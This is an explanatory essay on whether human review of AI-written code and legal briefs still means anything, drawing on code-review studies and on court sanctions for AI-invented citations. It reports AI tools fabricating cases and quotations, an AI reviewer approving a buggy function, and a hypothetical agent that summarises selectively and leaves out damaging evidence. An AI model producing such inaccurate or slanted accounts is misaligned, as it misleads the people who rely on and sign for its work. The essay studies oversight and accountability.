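*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for each engineer to merge twice as many pull requests within twelve months, with the help of AI.

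The researchers compared the change in each developer's monthly output after that person began using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while the comparison group goes from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 divided by 1.1, or a rise of about 36%. The company did not assign AI use at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The cautious estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Actual output per developer slightly more than doubled, but part of that rise occurred among all developers at once, and the researchers could not tell how much of that shared part AI had caused.

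The effect on review doesn't depend on that estimate, because reviewers had to deal with the extra pull requests whatever caused them.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
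| Share a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review, and the typical pull request was 74% longer. Almost all of the fall in human review was in reviews with written comments. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

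A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely. Reviewers also did not approve AI-written work more readily than other work. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments, were no less likely to get a human review, and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing. Review became thinner for all work, which suggests that volume was the cause.

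Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces. This gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few very busy people seem to account for it. Among people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the agents arrived, so agents probably explain only part of their low rate.

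*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, reports that most pull requests people had written with AI closed without an explicit review. Developers with little ownership of the code would normally get more scrutiny, but their AI-assisted pull requests went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

### Why few reverts prove little

The share of reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, fell slightly in He and colleagues' data. One might expect it to rise if review had become much worse. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after merging AI-written code. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and the researchers present them only as that.

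The revert rate is much weaker evidence about faults that nobody has found. A team reverts a change only after someone has noticed a fault, traced it to that change and decided to undo the change instead of writing a fix. If a system refunds one order in 5,000 twice, nobody may notice until an audit a year later. By then other code depends on the faulty lines, so the team will almost certainly repair them, and the revert rate won't include the fault.

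The revert rate can also fall while the number of failures rises. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4 while all pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8. A developer who started with 100 pull requests and five reverts would then have 180 and seven. The rate would drop from 5% to 3.9%, but customers would see two more failures.

Faults can go unnoticed for months, even in heavily used systems. Woodruff (2026) recounts in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* that Microsoft shipped a fix in July 2026 with a bug that made servers lock up under certain loads. In November, the bug caused a worldwide outage of Outlook and Teams. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, so it isn't evidence against agent-written code. But for more than three months, any study that judged changes by whether they were reverted would have counted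 the July fix as a success.

### How often reviewers catch faults

A more direct test is to plant bugs and count how many the reviewers find. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) did this with AI reviewers, which now review more pull requests than people do at the company He and colleagues studied. Each experiment used five short functions, each with one planted bug. When the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as getting the leap-year rule for centuries wrong, the AI reviewer found all of them on every run.

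Other bugs were visible only to someone who knew the business the code was for, and detection of these ranged from none to all, depending on the bug and the model. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known rates. On all five runs in one experiment, the reviewer raised a different, sensible-looking concern about whether the data were sorted, and declared the function correct. Five functions are far too few to give a general detection rate, but the pattern is plausible, because neither a model nor a human new to the business can spot a departure from a rule they haven't been told about.

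Anthropic tested people on a narrower task: approving or blocking commands that its coding agent, Claude Code, asks permission to run. The company compared human testers with an automated classifier on the same dangerous commands. According to a summary by Hyrax, the testers blocked 143 out of 1,053 (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

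Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in everyday use. This is weak evidence of inattention because most prompts concern harmless commands. If only 2% were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 98%. The test with known dangers is much better evidence. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, since it published these figures to explain why it was letting the classifier replace most of the prompts, but the fall from 17% to 5% fits the familiar habit of clicking through cookie notices.

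Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before starting work. A plan is shorter than the code, comes up less often and leaves room for preference, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Still, people seem to engage more with one substantial question than with fifty small ones.

### The arithmetic of a reviewer's day

Volume quickly affects what an approval can mean. In an invented example, a reviewer has five changes a day and spends 30 minutes on each. That takes two and a half hours and leaves the rest of the day for other work.

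| Changes per day | Time needed at 30 minutes each | Time per change within 2.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 hours | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 5 hours | 15 minutes |
| 50 | 25 hours | 3 minutes |

Reviewing twice as many changes is painful but possible if the reviewer gives up most other work. If each change also grows by 74%, as the median did at the company in He and colleagues' study, and reading time grows in proportion, ten changes take 8.7 hours. A tenfold increase doesn't fit into a day, because a reviewer who did nothing else for eight hours would have under ten minutes for each of the 50 changes.

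The company could hire nine more reviewers, or let the reviewer read the five riskiest changes properly and leave the other 45 to automated checks. The second option may well be sensible. But if the reviewer then approves all 50 changes in the same way, 45 of those approvals are nominal, and a colleague who relies on them can't tell which. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer read, which would at least make the records accurate.

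Counting approvals makes the problem worse, because a reviewer who spends three minutes on each approval scores ten times as high as one who spends half an hour. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to Amazon's software engineers, Terkowitz (2026) calls measures such as the number of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. He adds that they have so far correlated well with the results Amazon cares about, which helps explain why companies keep using them.

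### The case for not reading the code

Robert C. Martin, the author of the programming handbook *Clean Code*, had a more radical answer. He wrote in July 2026 that he read none of the code his agents produced, because reading it would take away the speed they offered. Instead he surrounded the agents with what he called "extreme constraints" and ended up with "very high confidence" in the result.

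His constraints included unit tests, which each check one small piece of the program, and scenarios written in near-plain English. They also included mutation testing, which checks the tests themselves. A tool deliberately introduces an error into the code, such as changing "within 30 days" to "within 29 days" in the refund rules, and reruns the tests. If they all pass, no test covers a refund on day 30, and the agent has to write one.

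Deliberately changing the code to see whether the tests fail can be a more thorough check than a hurried review by a tired colleague. But if a shop allows refunds for 14 days and the agent thinks the limit is 30, it may write both the code and the tests around the wrong number. Every deliberate change then makes a test fail, so the quality report looks excellent while the shop pays refunds it doesn't owe. A person still has to compare the code, the tests or a written specification with the policy.

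Martin later retreated in part. Mark Seemann, a programmer who writes about how developers can know that software works, reports in *Releasing AI-generated software* (2026) that Martin "walked back on his harness use". This seems to concern the setup around the agents more than the decision not to read their code. Seemann was less interested in Martin's changes of mind than in whether the original position could be right.

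Seemann first asked how anyone could know that unread code was correct, then conceded that reading code had never settled the question either. Code review is one of the more effective ways to find bugs, but careful reviewers still miss some. For Seemann, software engineering is essentially making falsifiable predictions about a program and getting quick feedback on them. Developers can do this without seeing the code, although their tests can still miss bugs that nobody thought to test for. He sees no inherent barrier to a process run entirely by AI if it makes fewer serious errors than the human process, but he does not claim that this has happened yet.

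The argument is sound within limits. "All 412 tests passed, and I did not read the code" truthfully describes what was checked, and it may give a colleague more information than a bare green tick. But tests, however good, don't justify the claim "I reviewed this code", so Martin's name on a review would mislead even if his confidence were entirely warranted.

A developer who releases unread code also has to answer for it. Seemann imagines one telling a judge that the AI wrote the bug. The judge replies that the developer signed off on the release and adds, "I can't send an LLM to prison". Seemann cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal to show that individual developers may have to take the blame. But that scandal involved deliberate cheating, and an honest mistake in refund code is far more likely to lose the company money and get the developer fired than to send anyone to prison. His broader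 point still holds, since the developer remains responsible for faults even if a lower error rate makes them rarer.

He expects people to bet that nothing will go wrong, and compares them to Tesla drivers in Denmark. In June 2026 the Danish traffic authority approved the company's self-driving system on condition that the human behind the wheel remains responsible. But a driver can see the road and brake. A developer who has approved refund code without reading it will probably first hear of a fault from a customer or an accountant, after the money has gone.

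## The lawyer's signature on a court filing

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has specified since 1938 what lawyers certify when they sign a filing in a US federal civil case. A developer who presses "approve" often has to guess what the click certifies, but a lawyer can look it up. Since 2023, judges have applied the rule to dozens of lawyers who cited cases that an AI had invented.

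### What Rule 11 makes the signer certify

At least one lawyer in the case must sign every pleading, motion and other paper, and people without a lawyer must sign their own. In an electronic filing, the signature is usually a typed name, backed by the fact that the paper went in through that lawyer's court account with the lawyer's authorisation. A paralegal may do the typing. By presenting the paper to the court, the signer certifies four things:

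1. The paper has no improper purpose, such as harassing the other side or running up its costs.
2. Existing law supports the legal arguments, or there is a nonfrivolous argument for changing it.
3. The factual claims have evidence behind them, or the paper identifies them as claims that will probably have evidence after further investigation.
4. Any denials of the other side's facts rest on the evidence or, if the paper says so, on reasonable belief or a lack of information.

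The signer certifies all this only "to the best of the person's knowledge, information, and belief", but must have formed that belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a lawyer reads the statute and the leading cases and argues that her client sued in time, but the judge rules against her. Her certificate was still true, because she had looked into the question and had a respectable argument. Rule 11 therefore mainly requires signers to state that they checked the filing and honestly believe it is correct.

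Federal appeals courts disagree about whether to sanction a lawyer who checks nothing but turns out to be right. The court in Philadelphia has said that such a lawyer can be sanctioned. The one in San Francisco has refused to sanction a lawyer for a well-founded complaint just because the inquiry was poor. A lawyer who signed an accurate AI draft without reading it would raise the same question, though a court would rarely have reason to ask how the filing was prepared.

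The legal scholar Alberto Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Harboring No Hallucinations* that for more than forty years courts asked whether a signer had acted in bad faith, and rarely punished anyone. In 1983 the Supreme Court, which approves the rules, added the duty of reasonable inquiry and made sanctions mandatory for violations. Lawyers complained that the changes deterred them from making novel arguments, and in 1993 the Court made sanctions discretionary again.

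The 1993 version also requires a party who wants sanctions to send the motion to the opponent and wait 21 days before filing it with the court. If the opponent withdraws or corrects the challenged paper in that time, the party can't file the motion. Even without a motion, a judge can order the signer to explain why the filing did not break the rule, and the 21-day wait does not apply.

The judge may sanction any lawyer, law firm or party responsible for the violation, but only as far as necessary to deter a repetition. Sanctions include fines, compulsory training, a reprimand and striking the paper from the record. The judge may not fine a client under Rule 11 for a lawyer's bad legal arguments, presumably because clients rely on their lawyers to judge whether an argument is sound.

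### The signer's own judgement

The Supreme Court explained how personal the certificate is in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). Ray LeFlore had signed papers alleging forgery in a copyright suit against Marvel. The trial judge found that the allegation had no basis and that LeFlore had not investigated it properly, and imposed a $100,000 sanction, which he eventually split between LeFlore and his firm.

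The firm appealed and won. The Supreme Court read the 1983 rule as applying only to the individual who signed. It reasoned that a signer could not rely on a trusted subordinate or a partner to make sure that a paper was sound. By signing, the signer told the court that they had applied their own judgement, which a firm can't do.

Since the 1993 amendment, a court must hold a firm jointly responsible for a violation by its partner, associate or employee, except in exceptional circumstances. The amendment did not change the signer's duty. This combination seems sensible, since the firm has the money to pay and can set up a system for checking drafts, while the signer is the last person able to stop a bad draft from being filed.

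The reasoning in *Pavelic* extends easily to an AI agent, which is one more subordinate to whom the signer can't hand over the duty. A federal court in Florida drew that conclusion in *Versant Funding*, a 2025 ruling that Rodriguez quotes, saying that lawyers cannot delegate checking to "AI, computers, robots, or any other form of technology". In *Flowz Digital*, the judge fined a California lawyer $3,500 even though he pointed out that he had used a tool from LexisNexis, one of the main legal research companies.

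But nobody expects a senior lawyer to redo a junior's research, so "own judgement" needs a more definite meaning. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the appeals court in New York said that lawyers must, at a minimum, read the authorities they rely on to confirm that they exist and are valid. Engineers have a comparable duty, called responsible charge, before they seal a design. Long before AI agents, some lawyers signed debt-collection suits in such bulk that it was doubtful they met Rule 11's version of this duty.

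### Five signatures on one brief

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas had to decide what each of five signatures meant. Lexos accused Overstock of infringing three patents on changing the image of a cursor on a website. Lexos's technical expert had used only half of the agreed definition of "cursor image", so Overstock asked the court to exclude his evidence.

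Sandeep Seth, one of Lexos's lawyers, used generative AI to help research and write the response and did not check what it produced. The response quoted a case called *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, which does not exist. The case number it gave belongs to a Social Security appeal. Judge Julie Robinson, who was reading the response, knew that appeal because she had presided over it.

Overstock's lawyers found the errors first and listed them in a table. Eight days later, Lexos asked to file a corrected version that also strengthened some of its arguments. The judge ordered every lawyer in the signature blocks to explain their conduct.

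| Lawyer | Part in the two defective filings | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth | Wrote most of them with AI and did not verify the citations | $5,000, loss of admission to the court, and an order to report himself to disciplinary authorities |
| Christopher Joe | Led the case and never looked at either document | $3,000 and an order to certify his firm's procedures |
| Kenneth Kula | Worked on the response to a different motion | $3,000 |
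| David Cooper | Read both in full on the day they were due, without checking citations | $1,000 |
| Michael Doell | Drafted some early sections of one of them | No further sanction |

Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) gives the penalties for the first three lawyers. Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026) gives the total for all four, which leaves $1,000 for Cooper. Reuters' *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief* (2026) gives a range of fines that also starts at $1,000.

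The judge found that all five had violated Rule 11 by signing filings that contained fabricated and misrepresented authority. One of them, Cooper, had done what many people would call reviewing. He was the local lawyer for a Texas team, and he received the drafts on the day of the deadline. He read every page and understood the arguments in general. None of the citations stood out to him, so he trusted the drafters to have got them right. He could truthfully have certified that he had read the brief, but under Rule 11 his signature certified more than that.

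Joe paid three times as much without having read any of the filing. The judge said she had set the penalties in proportion to each lawyer's role, and Joe was in charge of the case. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a 2025 Wyoming case, the court put more weight on who drafted the motion. It fined the lawyer who wrote it $3,000 and two others whose names appeared on it $1,000 each.

Rule 11 required only one signature on the Lexos papers. The other names probably made the team look stronger, and with each name the team told the court that another lawyer had made a reasonable inquiry. The court's docket listed a sixth lawyer, Eric Buether, as active more than a year after he had died. When the other lawyers answered the judge's order, Cooper signed a certificate of service, attached to Lexos Media IP's *Response to Show Cause Order* (2026). In it he stated that he had arranged for the document to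 be filed electronically, which was far easier to vouch for than a reasonable inquiry.

### When the client pays

Three days after the Lexos ruling, Affable Avenue, the defendant in a New York trademark suit, lost its whole case. Its lawyer, Steven Feldman, practised alone. Judge Katherine Polk Failla's account in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* begins with a brief he filed in June 2025. Feldman submitted papers with nonexistent cases or misattributed quotations three times, according to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026).

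The judge entered a default judgment, so Affable Avenue lost without a decision on whether it had done anything wrong. She relied on both the citations and Feldman's other conduct. He had kept filing unchecked AI output after court orders and warnings, and when she let him explain himself in person, he gave "many answers, only a few of which were true". At times he also claimed to take full responsibility.

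Feldman's acceptance of responsibility seems to have done little for his client, Affable Avenue. Its remedy is presumably to sue him for malpractice, as the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy remarks in *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026). To recover much, Affable Avenue would normally have to show that a competent lawyer would have got a better result, and Feldman or an insurer would have to be able to pay.

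A client may also share the blame. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery in Oregon. Three briefs filed over five months contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. In December 2025 the court sanctioned the client as well as the lawyers, and it called both the conduct and the penalties extreme.

### A filing that nobody signed

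Rule 11 depends on the court knowing who certified a filing. In *Andre v. Warden, FCI Danbury*, Judge Vernon Oliver decided in November 2025 that nobody had certified the motion before him. The motion, which sought to reopen a case, appeared to come from Jesse Andre, a federal prisoner without a lawyer. It was suspiciously well formatted and had a pasted image of a signature instead of a handwritten one. The envelope gave the address of Andre's prison in Texas but was postmarked in Jacksonville, Florida.

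Oliver asked who had written the motion. Andre replied that a typing service had helped with the mechanics and that the legal content was his own. The government then produced his prison emails, which showed that a business called Nuline Legal had sent him that reply under the subject line "Your draft as requested". At a hearing, Andre admitted that friends had used AI to draft motions for him and had filed some of them directly.

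The motion contained an invented case, invented quotations and more than a dozen misused authorities. Judge Oliver treated the missing signature as a separate violation and more than "a technical defect". Neither Andre nor the person who pasted in the signature image had personally signed, so Oliver could not tell who was certifying that anyone had made an inquiry. He admonished Andre and struck the motion but could not sanction whoever had written it.

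The US Patent and Trademark Office tries to prevent this by regulating the physical act of signing. A person can sign electronically by typing a name between two slashes, as in /Ana Ruiz/, but the person named must enter it personally. Neither a secretary nor an agent may do it for her, even with permission. This is stricter than the old law on rubber stamps, which let a person authorise somebody else to apply the mark.

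The patent office rule is hard to enforce, like the Linux kernel's ban on agents adding sign-offs, but it stops a lawyer from arguing that a general instruction covered the papers an agent signed. A patent lawyer whose agent signs and submits twenty papers overnight has broken the rule twenty times, whatever the papers contain. The office separately requires the signer to have made a reasonable inquiry, in wording close to Rule 11's.

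### Fifty rulings and a median fine of $2,000

Rodriguez collected 50 federal rulings on whether to sanction lawyers under Rule 11 for hallucinations, or material made up by an AI. The first is *Mata v. Avianca*, from June 2023, in which two New York lawyers cited nine nonexistent cases and kept defending them after the court asked questions. Six more date from 2024, and the other 43 from the first eleven months of 2025.

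The courts raised the issue of sanctions themselves in all 50 cases. They imposed sanctions under Rule 11 in 43 and under other powers in two. But they disagreed about how blameworthy a lawyer has to be. Most appeals courts ask whether the lawyer behaved reasonably. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits, which cover much of the South and West, require conduct close to contempt of court when a judge acts without a motion from the other side. The Second Circuit, which includes New York, requires actual bad faith.

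David Schwartz, who represented Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen in New York, cited three invented cases that Cohen had given him, assuming that another lawyer had found them. The judge called this extreme carelessness, but not bad faith, and did not sanction him. In Louisiana, where the test is reasonableness, the lawyer in *Nora v. M & A Transport*, who also cited three invented cases, paid $1,000 and had to take a course.

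The bad-faith requirement does not reliably protect lawyers even in New York, because several judges there have treated presenting invented cases as bad faith in itself. Oliver followed them in *Andre*. The result can therefore depend on the judge as well as the circuit.

In the 31 cases in Rodriguez's tables with a fine, individual fines ranged from $250 to $7,500. The median total per case was $2,000, and in twelve cases the total was $1,000 or less. The Fifth Circuit's sanction of 18 February 2026 was similar, at $2,500, but another appellate order fined each lawyer $15,000. Orders to pay the other side's legal costs were much larger. The lawyer in *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, who had filed hallucinated material in four related cases, owed $85,567.75.

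Rodriguez argues that sanctions have failed to deter because they are too uncertain, too slow and too small. In a hypothetical case, a lawyer saves $900 per brief by skipping three hours of citation checks at $300 an hour. If one such brief in a hundred leads to a $2,000 fine, the expected fine is $20 per brief. Adding a costs order of $23,000, roughly the amount in *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, raises the expected cost to $250, still less than the $900 saved. These figures exclude embarrassment, lost clients and the risk to the lawyer's licence, which probably matter more than the fine to most lawyers.

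He would have all courts apply a reasonableness test, award costs without waiting for a motion, and abolish the 21-day safe harbor for nonexistent authorities. The first two proposals are fairly easy to defend. But the third would give a lawyer who discovers a fake citation less reason to withdraw it quickly, although under his draft a judge could still take the withdrawal into account.

The rise from six rulings to 43 is weaker evidence of failed deterrence than it looks, because lawyers were also using AI much more and judges had learned to look for its mistakes. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private US firms used generative AI at work. Nobody can say whether the share of AI-assisted briefs with invented cases rose or fell without knowing how many such briefs lawyers wrote. Deterrence also depends on people weighing the risk, whereas Cooper seems to have had a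 deadline and noticed nothing odd.

The 50 rulings are also only a small part of the problem. Rodriguez left out pending cases, cases involving people without lawyers, and cases in which the judge only gave a warning. State courts have their own rules and cases, and a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin lists examples from around the world. No list can include a fake citation that a lawyer withdrew within the 21 days, before any judge heard of it, or one that nobody noticed.

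### The easiest error to catch

An invented case is one of the easiest legal errors to detect. Anyone with access to a legal database can search for the name and find nothing, and software can check a whole brief this way in seconds. Rule 11 therefore arguably works best where it is least needed, on mistakes that inexpensive software would have caught.

Checking whether a cited case exists takes only a minute, but people have still missed fake citations. A quick check doesn't help if everyone assumes that somebody else has done it. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge issued an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on cases that do not exist, and the appeals court had to undo it. Michael Wilner, whom a California court had appointed to hear part of an insurance dispute, admitted that fake authorities in a brief had persuaded him, or at least intrigued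 him, until he tried to read them.

The Lexos brief also contained errors that a search for the case name would have missed. One passage stated the law correctly but attributed a real quotation about cross-examining experts to the wrong court. More seriously, the brief cited *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan*, a real patent case, to show that courts may admit an expert who used an incorrect definition. In that case the appeals court had approved excluding expert evidence because it relied on an impermissible definition. A reader had to read as far as a footnote in the decision to discover that it helped the other side.

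In a brief with 30 authorities, confirming that each exists might take half an hour, at a minute apiece. Reading the relevant part of each and comparing it with the brief might take seven and a half hours, at 15 minutes apiece. *Park v. Kim* supports the longer check, since a lawyer who has only confirmed that a case exists hasn't read it. But when an agent produces a draft in ten minutes, a lawyer may be tempted to do only the half-hour check and call it reasonable.

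Judges punish misused cases as well as invented ones. Oliver's definition of a hallucination includes summaries that "distort or materially alter what a case actually decided", and most of the examples he listed from Andre's motion involved real authorities. But an invented case often prompts closer scrutiny of a brief. Once research tools routinely block nonexistent citations, a brief that misuses real cases but invents none may attract much less suspicion.

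### Extra certificates about AI

Some judges have responded by asking for another signature. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they would not use generative AI to draft filings or that a human would check anything it wrote against printed reports or a traditional legal database. Other judges adopted their own versions. Later that year the Fifth Circuit proposed a similar certificate for its appeals, but it dropped the proposal in 2024 after lawyers objected.

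The main objection to separate AI certificates is that Rule 11 already requires lawyers to check their citations. A lawyer who cites an invented case has broken the rule whether it came from an AI or a human assistant. The certificates also differ from judge to judge, so a lawyer can do the work properly and still use the wrong form. Because the main research services have AI built in, the certificates increasingly apply to almost every brief, and a judge learns very little from them about any one brief. Like the kernel's disclosure tag, they also depend on people admitting that they used AI.

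Raymond Brescia, a law professor whose work Rodriguez discusses, thinks that rules applying before a filing usefully complement sanctions that come after it. The best argument for such rules is that they can remind lawyers of their duty just before they file. Rule 11's certificate is implicit, and few lawyers reread the rule before signing. Having to state whether a human had checked every citation might have made Cooper call Seth on the afternoon of the deadline. It probably would not have changed the conduct of Feldman, who ignored direct orders.

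A certificate seems more useful when a judge imposes it on a particular lawyer after a failure. In *Mattox*, the court knew what had gone wrong and who had to change. It let the lawyer who had signed the defective papers stay on the case on condition that he personally verify every future filing and certify that he had done so.

### Arguments the brief leaves out

All of these checks start from something written in the filing. An agent can also harm a client by omitting the best argument, which leaves the lawyer no citation to look up. Rule 11 hardly addresses such omissions, because the signature certifies the claims and arguments that the filing contains. A brief can be accurate in every line, satisfy the rule and still lose a case that a better brief would have won.

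This happened in *Mata*. The airline argued that the passenger had missed a two-year deadline under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Rodriguez points out that the New York appeals court had not settled whether the airline's bankruptcy could suspend that deadline. The lawyers could have used real law to argue that it did. They might well have lost, but their client never found out whether the argument would have worked. The $5,000 sanction was for the fake cases and the attempts to defend them.

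Whether a court faults a lawyer for repeating an agent's slanted summary may depend on how she checked it. Suppose an agent reads 4,000 pages of a company's emails and reports that customers rarely complained about a faulty heater. It counted only formal complaints and left out 60 angry messages to the sales team. If the lawyer repeats the claim in a brief, she certifies that it has evidentiary support, and the count of formal complaints does provide some. A court might find her inquiry unreasonable if she opened none of the emails, but would be less likely to if she had read a sample that happened to contain no angry ones.

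The line is even harder to draw in law, because advocates are supposed to put their client's case in its best light. Judges don't punish a lawyer merely for being wrong about the law. The American Bar Association's model ethics rules, which most states have adopted in some form, do require lawyers to disclose controlling authority that goes directly against their client if the other side has missed it. But the rule covers only authority the lawyer knows about. An agent may find a damaging case, decide it is unhelpful and leave it out of the memo, and the lawyer can then sign in good faith without knowing about the case.

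A reasonable inquiry into an agent's draft should therefore include some work that doesn't start from the draft. The lawyer could write down the issues before opening it and see which ones are missing. She could ask a colleague, or a second agent that hasn't seen the first one's work, to prepare the other side's argument. She could then read the leading cases for both sides. For the heater, she could search the emails herself for words an unhappy customer would use. This would take her about an afternoon, and she could honestly certify that she had looked for what was missing, though not that she had found all of it.

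## Lawsuits, affidavits and refusals signed in bulk before AI agents

A lawyer who files a few briefs a month has time to spend an afternoon looking for what a draft leaves out, but lawyers who collect consumer debts handle far more documents. By the early 1990s, computers were filling in collection letters from lists of overdue accounts, and thousands of letters a week could go out under one lawyer's name. Bank employees later signed foreclosure papers at a similar pace, and doctors at a health insurer signed refusals to pay even faster. None of them used AI agents, but courts and regulators had to decide what a signature means on a document that the signer had no time to read.

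### A lawyer's name on a million letters

In 1991 Christ Clomon received five letters about $9.42 she allegedly owed for magazines. They were on the letterhead of P.D. Jackson, attorney-at-law, and carried his signature. Cabranes (1993) recounts in *Clomon v. Jackson* that Jackson was a lawyer who worked part-time for the collection agency that sent the letters. The agency wrote to about a million people a year for the same client. Its computer inserted each debtor's name and balance into a form letter and printed it with a copy of Jackson's signature. He had approved the forms and the procedure for sending them, but he never saw Clomon's file or any of the letters sent to her.

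The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act bans false or misleading statements in collecting a debt, including a false implication that a communication comes from a lawyer. Jackson's letterhead was literally accurate, but the federal appeals court in New York ruled against him and upheld damages of $1,000, the most the statute allows. In the court's view, a lawyer's signature implies that the lawyer has formed an opinion about how to handle that particular debtor's case.

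*Clomon* distinguishes approving a procedure from signing each letter. A developer who signs for an agent's code without reading it, on the grounds that it passed the tests, is in Jackson's position.

In *Avila v. Rubin*, Evans (1996) applied the same reasoning to Albert Rubin, an Illinois lawyer whose office sent 270,000 letters a year, or one every 27 seconds of the working day. About 35 employees without law degrees used a training manual Rubin had written to decide who should get a letter. Evans wrote that a debtor who hears from a lawyer "knows the price of poker has just gone up". The letter implies that a lawyer controlled or supervised the process and judged, after consideration, that this person was a candidate for legal action.

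Courts call this requirement meaningful attorney involvement. In *Nielsen v. Dickerson* (2002), the lawyer looked at nearly every account for a few seconds each to catch gaps and errors in the data. The appeals court in Chicago called that review "ministerial", or clerical. He had not assessed whether any debt was valid or chosen who would receive a letter.

A firm might try to avoid the problem by admitting that no lawyer had checked. One law firm printed this admission on the back of its letters, but in *Lesher* (2011) the appeals court in Philadelphia gave it no effect because it contradicted the front, where the firm presented itself as handling the debt. The New York court had seemed more open to disclaimers. Companies that want to label unread work as unread face the same difficulty, since readers may notice the name and miss the small print.

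### Four seconds on a lawsuit

In 2011, the New Jersey law firm Pressler & Pressler was producing hundreds of lawsuits a day. McNulty (2014), in *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, describes how the firm prepared one against Daniel Bock. Midland, a company that had bought Bock's credit-card debt, sent the firm his details electronically. Software and non-lawyers checked, among other things, that Bock was alive, was not bankrupt and had a verifiable address, and that the deadline for suing had not passed. They then filled in a standard one-page complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit.

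Ralph Gulko, the lawyer who approved the firm's New Jersey complaints, saw the draft on one screen and a summary of the data and any warnings on another. If the two matched and nothing looked odd, he typed "GD", for "good", and the system added his signature. Computer records showed that he had Bock's file open for four seconds. He reviewed 673 complaints that day, which would have taken 45 minutes at four seconds each, and rejected ten.

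The complaint first alleged that Midland now owned Bock's account. Nobody at the firm had read the card agreement or the document that transferred the debt, and its software had not checked them either. Even a perfect comparison of his two screens would not have told Gulko whether his client had the right to sue.

McNulty held that a lawyer's signature on a complaint signals to the debtor that the lawyer knows the creditor's case reasonably well and has exercised professional judgement. For that to be true, the lawyer must have written the complaint or reviewed it carefully, and made a reasonable inquiry, a standard McNulty took from Rule 11 and its New Jersey counterpart. He did not object to automation, since the law "does not mandate drudgery", and he set no minimum review time. He wrote that the four-second review might have mattered less if Gulko had learned what was in the agreement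 and the transfer in some other way.

An earlier New York decision, *Miller v. Upton, Cohen & Slamowitz* (2009), set more specific requirements. The lawyer had to look at the card agreement and the client's own file, and could not rely on another lawyer's review instead. These requirements are easier to enforce than "reasonable inquiry", but they could require a lawyer to reread the same standard agreement 600 times a day.

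Bock was awarded $1,000. In 2016 the appeals court set the judgment aside without deciding whether four seconds was enough. A new Supreme Court ruling had raised the question of whether Bock had standing, which here depended on whether he had suffered a concrete injury. McNulty (2017), in the same case, *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, found that he had standing and entered the judgment again. Pressler had meanwhile agreed to a separate consent order with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US government agency, over mass-produced lawsuits, according to the trade publication insideARM.

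### One lawyer and 138,000 lawsuits

The CFPB's largest case of this kind was against Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia firm with between 8 and 16 lawyers and hundreds of other staff. According to the CFPB's *Complaint* (2014), the firm sued more than 350,000 people in Georgia in five years. In 2009 and 2010 a single lawyer signed about 138,000 of the suits, or roughly 1,300 a week. In a 40-hour week with no other work, that would have left under two minutes for each suit. The firm allegedly expected its lawyers to spend less than a minute on each, and they used that time to look for spelling and grammar mistakes.

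Fox Business reported in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sues debt collection firm for mass-produced law suits* that the firm strongly denied the allegations. The firm failed to get the case dismissed in July 2015 and settled in January 2016 for $3.1 million, about $9 for each of the 350,000 suits, without admitting or denying the allegations.

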